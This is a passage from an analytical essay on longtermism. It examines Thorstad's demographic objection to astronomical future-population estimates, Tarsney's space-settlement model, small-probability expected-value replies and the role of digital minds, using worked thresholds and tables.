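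Crowding is a plausible motive for mass migration, but a few people may leave for other reasons, such as religion, curiosity or a wish to govern themselves, and a few are enough. When the settled region in Tarsney's original model reaches a radius of about 2,200 light-years, it contains a million stars, and the border passes about 140 new ones a year. To settle those, each settled star would have to send out one ship about every seven thousand years. Older worlds could also send ships further ahead. With steps of 100 light-years, the border would move at 0.05 of the speed of light even with a thousand-year wait between steps, and the threshold would be 0.00008.

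Slow ships would help Thorstad's case more than patient colonists do. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) considers ships that travel at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light and take roughly 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars. A colony can launch about ten ships in that time, so the pace of expansion depends on how fast the stars drift past one another rather than on the colony's own growth. If the border moved at the speed of these ships, the threshold would be about 0.0000008 a year, far below Thorstad's.

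### Colonies that don't fill

In all these versions, every colony eventually fills up. If colonists instead had the family sizes that demographers project for Earth, most colonies would die out. At 1.66 births per woman, the American rate that Geruso and Spears use, 10,000 settlers would have fewer than 40,000 descendants in total, however rich the planet was.

Tarsney conceded in a footnote to a 2019 draft of *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that his model departs from standard demography, because its population keeps growing as long as there are new stars to settle.

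Low growth would also weaken the motive for leaving. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) calculates how fast humanity would have to spread to make room for a growing population. At 2% growth, the settled volume must also grow by 2% a year, and its border must eventually expand at nearly the speed of light. With zero growth, this pressure disappears, and people can spread among the stars at any pace.

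If a population spreads out without growing, it adds no lives, so the longtermist option is worth only what it would be worth if everyone stayed on Earth. Tarsney works out that case separately, assuming Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years and its population stays at about the present level. The option is better only if the yearly risk is below about one in 83 million. That is less than a thousandth of Thorstad's threshold for slow settlers, so whether colonists multiply matters much more than how long they wait.

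Partial failure matters much less. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models a galaxy in which only some planets are suitable and settlements have limited lifetimes, so only a fraction of the planets are inhabited at any time. If half of Tarsney's stars were empty, the value from the stars would halve, but the threshold would fall by only 16%, because of the same fourth root. Even if 99% were empty, the threshold would fall by a factor of about three.

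All the thresholds also depend on Tarsney's very low value for p. He mentions an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that implies 10⁻⁷, five million times as high. With that value, the longtermist option ranks higher at any yearly risk below about 6% even if nobody ever leaves Earth, so the speed of settlement cannot change the ranking. This assumes that about six billion people will still live on Earth in a thousand years, which the projections in the previous section give reason to doubt.

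### Delay in a region of fixed size

Slow settlement lowers the estimate so much in Tarsney's model because the settled region keeps growing. If humanity fills a region of fixed size and then stops, a delay matters only because humanity may die out before the region is full. For a solar system that takes ten centuries to fill, the chance of surviving the delay is 0.99 if the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, and 0.11 if it is 20%. A longtermist who thinks humanity will be safe can accept Thorstad's thousand years and reduce the estimate by only 1%.

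The speed of settlement matters less if humanity lasts long enough to fill the galaxy. This is why the slowdown causes only about a 1,100-fold reduction in the last row of the first table, where the faster settlers have often reached the edge of the Milky Way and run short of new stars. At Thorstad's speed, settlers need 26 million years to cover 130,000 light-years. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10³⁶ lives assumes that humanity lives in the galaxy for ten trillion years, nearly 400,000 times as long. A delay of 26 million years would at least halve the expected contribution of the most distant stars only if the risk of extinction were about three in a million per century or higher.

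## Uncertain forecasts and digital minds

Most of Thorstad's critics accept that the population may shrink, but they reply that even a small chance of a vast population keeps the expected number of future lives enormous.

### A small chance of a large population

Suppose someone is 99% confident in the projection of 30 billion future lives. They put the other 1% on MacAskill's future, in which ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years. The expected number of future lives is

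0.99 × 3 × 10¹⁰ + 0.01 × 5 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴.

That is about 17,000 times the projection, so being almost sure that Thorstad is right lowers a longtermist's estimate only to a hundredth of MacAskill's. The projection has a 99% probability but contributes 0.006% of the total. For it to contribute half, the probability of MacAskill's future would have to fall to six in ten million.

This is why Ord thought adding the possibility of population collapse would barely change the expected value. Even a 90% chance of collapse would only reduce it by a factor of ten. He made a similar point about humanity's lifespan. The nautilus has survived about 500 million years. A one in 400 chance of humanity lasting as long would alone add 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan, more than the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Ord wondered whether a better critique would accept the estimates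 as expected values and question expected value itself, since so much of it comes from unlikely extremes.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the same reply in December 2025, with larger numbers. In one example, the blogger starts from 10³⁰ future lives, gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right, and then divides by 100 for Thorstad's arguments about risk and by another 100 for his argument about population. That leaves 10²⁴ lives, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion still saves 10¹⁵ lives in expectation. The blogger argues that an objection can cancel a huge payoff only if the probability falls as fast as the payoff grows, and that the expected value remains huge for anyone unsure whether it falls that fast.

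Bentham's Bulldog also claims that the expected number of future people is infinite, because the chance of infinitely many is above zero. But as a commenter pointed out, every other action then has infinite expected value too, so the argument no longer shows an advantage over bed nets. The argument is more useful with finite numbers.

Applied to the $250 billion biosecurity programme, the 99-to-1 mixture gives these results, which are new calculations:

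| Model | Cost per life-year with the mixture | Probability of MacAskill's future needed to reach $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.025 to $0.10 | 2 to 10 in a million |
| 2 | $6 to $320 | 0.06% to 3% |
| 3 | $4 to $10 | 0.04% to 0.1% |

The programme costs less per life-year than Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated, because MacAskill's future lasts 500 times as long as theirs. If the 1% were applied to their own million-year future instead, each life-year would cost a hundred times their estimate, and the programme would meet the $100 benchmark only in Model 1. So whether a longtermist's case survives a hundredfold reduction in the expected future depends on how large a future they started with.

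### What the 1% has to cover

Thorstad objects to the way longtermists choose these probabilities. He says they take a claim that looks implausible, offer little new evidence for it, assign it a 1% probability anyway, and rely on the size of the payoff to make the expected value high. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and one of the people Thorstad criticizes, answers that he was explaining how expected value works, and that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thinks Thorstad is far too confident about the limits of future technology, and doubts that anyone can extrapolate standard population models past the invention of artificial wombs. Wilkinson calls Chappell's 2023 reply persuasive in a footnote to *How to neglect the long term*.

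Chappell is right that the demographic evidence can't justify near-certainty. Raftery and Ševčíková, whose forecast supports Thorstad, still give a 10% chance that world fertility will be at or above replacement in 2300. Records covering a few generations are not enough to put the chance of an eventual recovery as low as one in a million.

But a 10% chance of replacement fertility in 2300 doesn't imply a 10% chance of MacAskill's future. In an earlier comment about extinction risk, Thorstad wrote that "form matters". A probability of 10⁻⁵ that risk will fall ten-thousandfold within 200 years and never rise again is great news for longtermists. If they put most of their probability on futures in which risk falls but occasionally flares up, the expected value is much lower.

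The same applies to population. A 1% chance that ten billion people live on Earth for 10,000 years and then dwindle away adds only ten billion expected lives, a third of the projection. If they instead live there for 500 million years, the same 1% chance adds 500 trillion.

The reply works only for someone who also gives some weight to extinction risk becoming almost zero in the 1% case. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, a 1% chance of a steady ten billion people raises the expected total only from 20 billion lives to 20.2 billion. At a risk of 1% per century, it raises the total from about 30 billion to 40 billion, and at 0.1% to about 130 billion.

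*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts that weight at 5% or 10% because a benign superintelligent AI, space settlement or something unforeseen might secure humanity's survival. When a commenter asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low. If 0.5% is too low, longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities at this step.

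### Tarsney's calculation under uncertainty

Thorstad took his settlement model from Tarsney but left out what Tarsney does next. The thresholds for extinction risk treat every other input as known, which Tarsney considers a mistake in the end. Rather than invent a full probability distribution for each input, he sets a minimum probability for each favourable assumption, and argues that anyone who went lower would be overconfident. If humanity survives the next thousand years, he gives at least:

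- one in a thousand to settling the stars
- one in a thousand, given settlement, to a yearly extinction risk of one in a million or less
- one in a hundred, given settlement, to an expansion speed of at least 0.8 of the speed of light
- one in a million, given settlement, to "Dyson spheres", structures that capture a star's energy, here to power computers running 10²⁵ happy minds at a time.

The remaining probability goes to less favourable values, including a humanity that never leaves Earth and a yearly risk of 0.1%. He keeps his very low estimate of what $1 million can do, a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ increase in the chance of surviving the thousand years. The results are multiples of the public health option:

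| Favourable assumptions | Minimum joint probability | Minimum value of the longtermist option |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Settlement, low risk | 10⁻⁶ | 47 |
| Settlement, digital minds | 10⁻⁹ | 1,100 |
| Settlement, low risk, digital minds | 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

A unit conversion error makes the figures that include digital minds ten times too low, which only strengthens Thorstad's conclusion. The calculations below keep his lower value.

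If settlers spread at Thorstad's slower speed, 0.005 of the speed of light, the 47 in the second row falls to about 0.04, and public health is the better option. To reverse that ranking, a longtermist would have to assign a probability of about 2% to Tarsney's original speed, or believe that $1 million reduces risk by much more than Tarsney assumes. With digital minds and low risk, the slower speed cuts the value from 1.6 × 10¹¹ to about 1.4 × 10⁸, which doesn't change the ranking. So even given uncertainty about the future, the demographic objection can change the ranking if the settlers are human, but not if they are digital minds.

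They do so at a very low probability. The chance that the $1 million makes the difference and that a safe digital future follows is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The Global Priorities Institute warns in its summary that the lead comes from "possibly minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". Philosophers call such probabilities Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, and many doubt that people should act on them.

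Tarsney suggests testing how much a ranking of options depends on improbable outcomes by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and seeing how high that probability must be before the ranking changes. He thinks the longtermist option's advantage might depend on outcomes with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. For someone who thinks $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival by 10⁻⁷, and that each favourable assumption is more likely than not, the figure might be 10⁻⁸ or more.

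In that product, the factor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is small because $1 million buys a tiny share of humanity's effort, so larger donations would raise it. The factor of 10⁻¹² is a judgement about what kind of future is possible and likely, and pooling donations would not raise it. Someone who dislikes betting on remote possibilities therefore has more reason to object to the 10⁻¹².

An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of Dyson spheres or of such fast settlement might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case these possibilities would add nothing. Tarsney called this overconfident but admitted that his own minimum estimates are partly subjective.

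### Can longtermists afford every concession?

Thorstad answered the small-probability reply in February 2025 in *#18 David Thorstad*, the podcast episode in which he described "shedding zeros". Pierson and Gibert asked him whether longtermism could still hold given an unlikely future of 10¹⁶ lives. He said that dropping to 10¹⁶ might already eliminate the longtermists' advantage. That figure is eight orders of magnitude below Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴, but equal to Bostrom's estimate for Earth.

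Thorstad then imagines a listener who gives up eight orders of magnitude over demography, and later another nine over the claim that extinction risk will soon fall permanently. He accepts that each reply may work on its own, but says the move "can't just keep being repeated". The total of seventeen exceeds the ten or fifteen orders of magnitude he thinks longtermists start with.

Tarsney's model can test this. The table assumes his original speed and an extinction risk of one in a million per year. It again gives the value of the longtermist option as a multiple of the value of public health. Here p is the increase in the chance of survival that $1 million buys.

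| Settlers | p | No concessions | After eight orders | After seventeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Human | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.002 |
| Digital | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Digital | 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹² |

Thorstad is right that, with human settlers, the two concessions together eliminate the longtermist option's lead, even with the much higher value of p. The option stays far ahead if the settlers are digital minds. Doubts about digital minds would also reduce that lead, and at Tarsney's probability of one in a million they would eliminate almost all of it in the third row. However, the eight orders of magnitude conceded for demography are based on human birth rates, which may have little to do with how many digital minds there are.

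The full reductions from each concession can also be combined only if the concessions are independent. Suppose that settling the stars, becoming safe from extinction and having a huge population each have a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million, a loss of six orders of magnitude. But if settlement has a 1% chance, a settled humanity has a 50% chance of being safe, and a safe and settled humanity has a 50% chance of having a huge population, the chance of all three is 0.25%, a loss of less than three orders of magnitude. Thorstad himself criticised Millett and Snyder-Beattie for multiplying estimates of things that depend on one another.

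There are good reasons to expect large populations, space settlement and safety to occur together. People or machines with a strong drive to expand would multiply and settle new stars. Scattered colonies would be safer from at least some disasters, and if Geruso and Spears are right, a small population is more fragile than a large one. Tarsney notes that such correlations would raise the expected value further.

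Safety and population size could also work against each other. People in rich, stable societies tend to have few children today, so the safest human future could be one with a small population. Technologies that make a vast population possible might also create new dangers. If safety and size do conflict, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the loss. Either way, both sides need to estimate the probability of whole futures rather than add up a separate penalty for each objection.

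Some penalties do add almost in full. Whether $1 million reduces risk by 10⁻⁷ or by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ has little to do with how many people will live a million years from now. The same is true of moral objections, such as the view that people have stronger duties to those alive today.

Thorstad plans to combine objections of both kinds in a book called *Beyond Longtermism*. He described it as his next project in an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, and no publisher or release date seems to have been announced since. He is sceptical of what he calls "one shot" objections, because longtermism starts with such a large advantage that any single objection would need a very strong claim to defeat it. The book will offer a "web of challenges", each based on fairly weak assumptions. It will end with a case for short- and medium-term alternatives.

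### Digital minds

Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his calculations because it is unclear whether people can or will create them and how valuable doing so would be, and because their population might change in quite different ways from a human one. Later in the working paper, he accepts that this difference could help longtermists, since digital populations "programmed to value expansion" might come much closer than humans would to filling the available room.

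His critics treat this as a likely route to a vast population. In the discussion under Mathers's post, a commenter addressed as Ryan saw no strong analogy between today's low fertility and how a future civilisation would use the resources of space. He wrote that a variety of people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds eventually, and that no group clearly opposes it.

The possibility of digital minds is a strong reply to the demographic evidence. Falling birth rates reflect what parents want and the time and money it takes to raise children. Copying a digital mind would involve no pregnancy or childhood, so the number of minds would depend on computing power and the decisions of whoever controlled it. But this reply requires several assumptions.

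An estimate that counts digital minds assumes that computers can support conscious experience. If they can't, the estimate should count only biological lives, however many computers there are.

Each digital mind must matter enough morally for their total value to be enormous. According to Tarsney, it seems natural to multiply the minds' interests by the probability that they have experiences if that is the only doubt, but it is less clear that people should decide by expected value if the doubt is partly a moral one about which beings count.

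A large population of miserable minds would be a catastrophe on the totalist view that Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument. Tarsney's minimum values assume that the outcomes outside his happy Dyson-sphere scenario are not bad on average. If happy and miserable digital futures of the same size were equally likely, their contributions to expected value would cancel out, however many minds they contained.

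For an estimate of vast numbers of digital minds to be right, somebody has to want large numbers of conscious minds throughout the period it covers. Programming machines to expand is not enough, because unconscious machines could spread through the galaxy just as well. If consciousness uses computing power without helping a machine to spread, competition might favour machines that lack it. Thorstad's concession therefore makes it more likely that machines will fill the galaxy, but not necessarily that they will be beings whose lives have value.

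Ordinary doubt about these assumptions does not remove the advantage. In Tarsney's scenarios, a star supports 300 million humans or 10²⁵ digital minds, a difference of more than sixteen orders of magnitude. Assigning a 10% chance each to consciousness, moral status and the motive to expand would reduce that difference by three orders of magnitude if they were independent. If the assumption of good lives fails, however, the expected value can become negative.

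Relying on digital minds also changes which future longtermists are trying to protect. If digital minds make up nearly all expected future lives, human survival is valuable mainly as a step towards creating them. Thorstad points out that people who accept this may want to focus on the development and safety of digital populations, "even at the expense of" human safety and well-being. He leaves readers to decide what to make of that.

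Tarsney's model has a similar implication, because he counts any intelligent civilisation in the reachable universe as a success. Most of the expected value might survive if conscious and flourishing machines replaced humanity, a conclusion that many people who want to prevent human extinction would reject. An engineered plague that left no civilisation behind would still be an immense loss.

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post thought the case for reducing existential risk now needs so many extra assumptions that it will appeal to fewer people, including funders. The original argument was that dangerous technology could prevent a huge number of people from ever living. The revised version adds that the same technology, used well, could eliminate the other risks, and that there is a small chance of a huge population afterwards.

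Digital minds would also weaken the case for increasing the human population. Alexandrie and Eden's package of bed nets and capital has a large effect because each extra person leads to more people in every later generation. If the size of the future population depends on computing power instead, that effect ends once digital minds predominate. Low birth rates would then threaten the long-term future mainly if humanity became too small to develop digital minds, or died out first.
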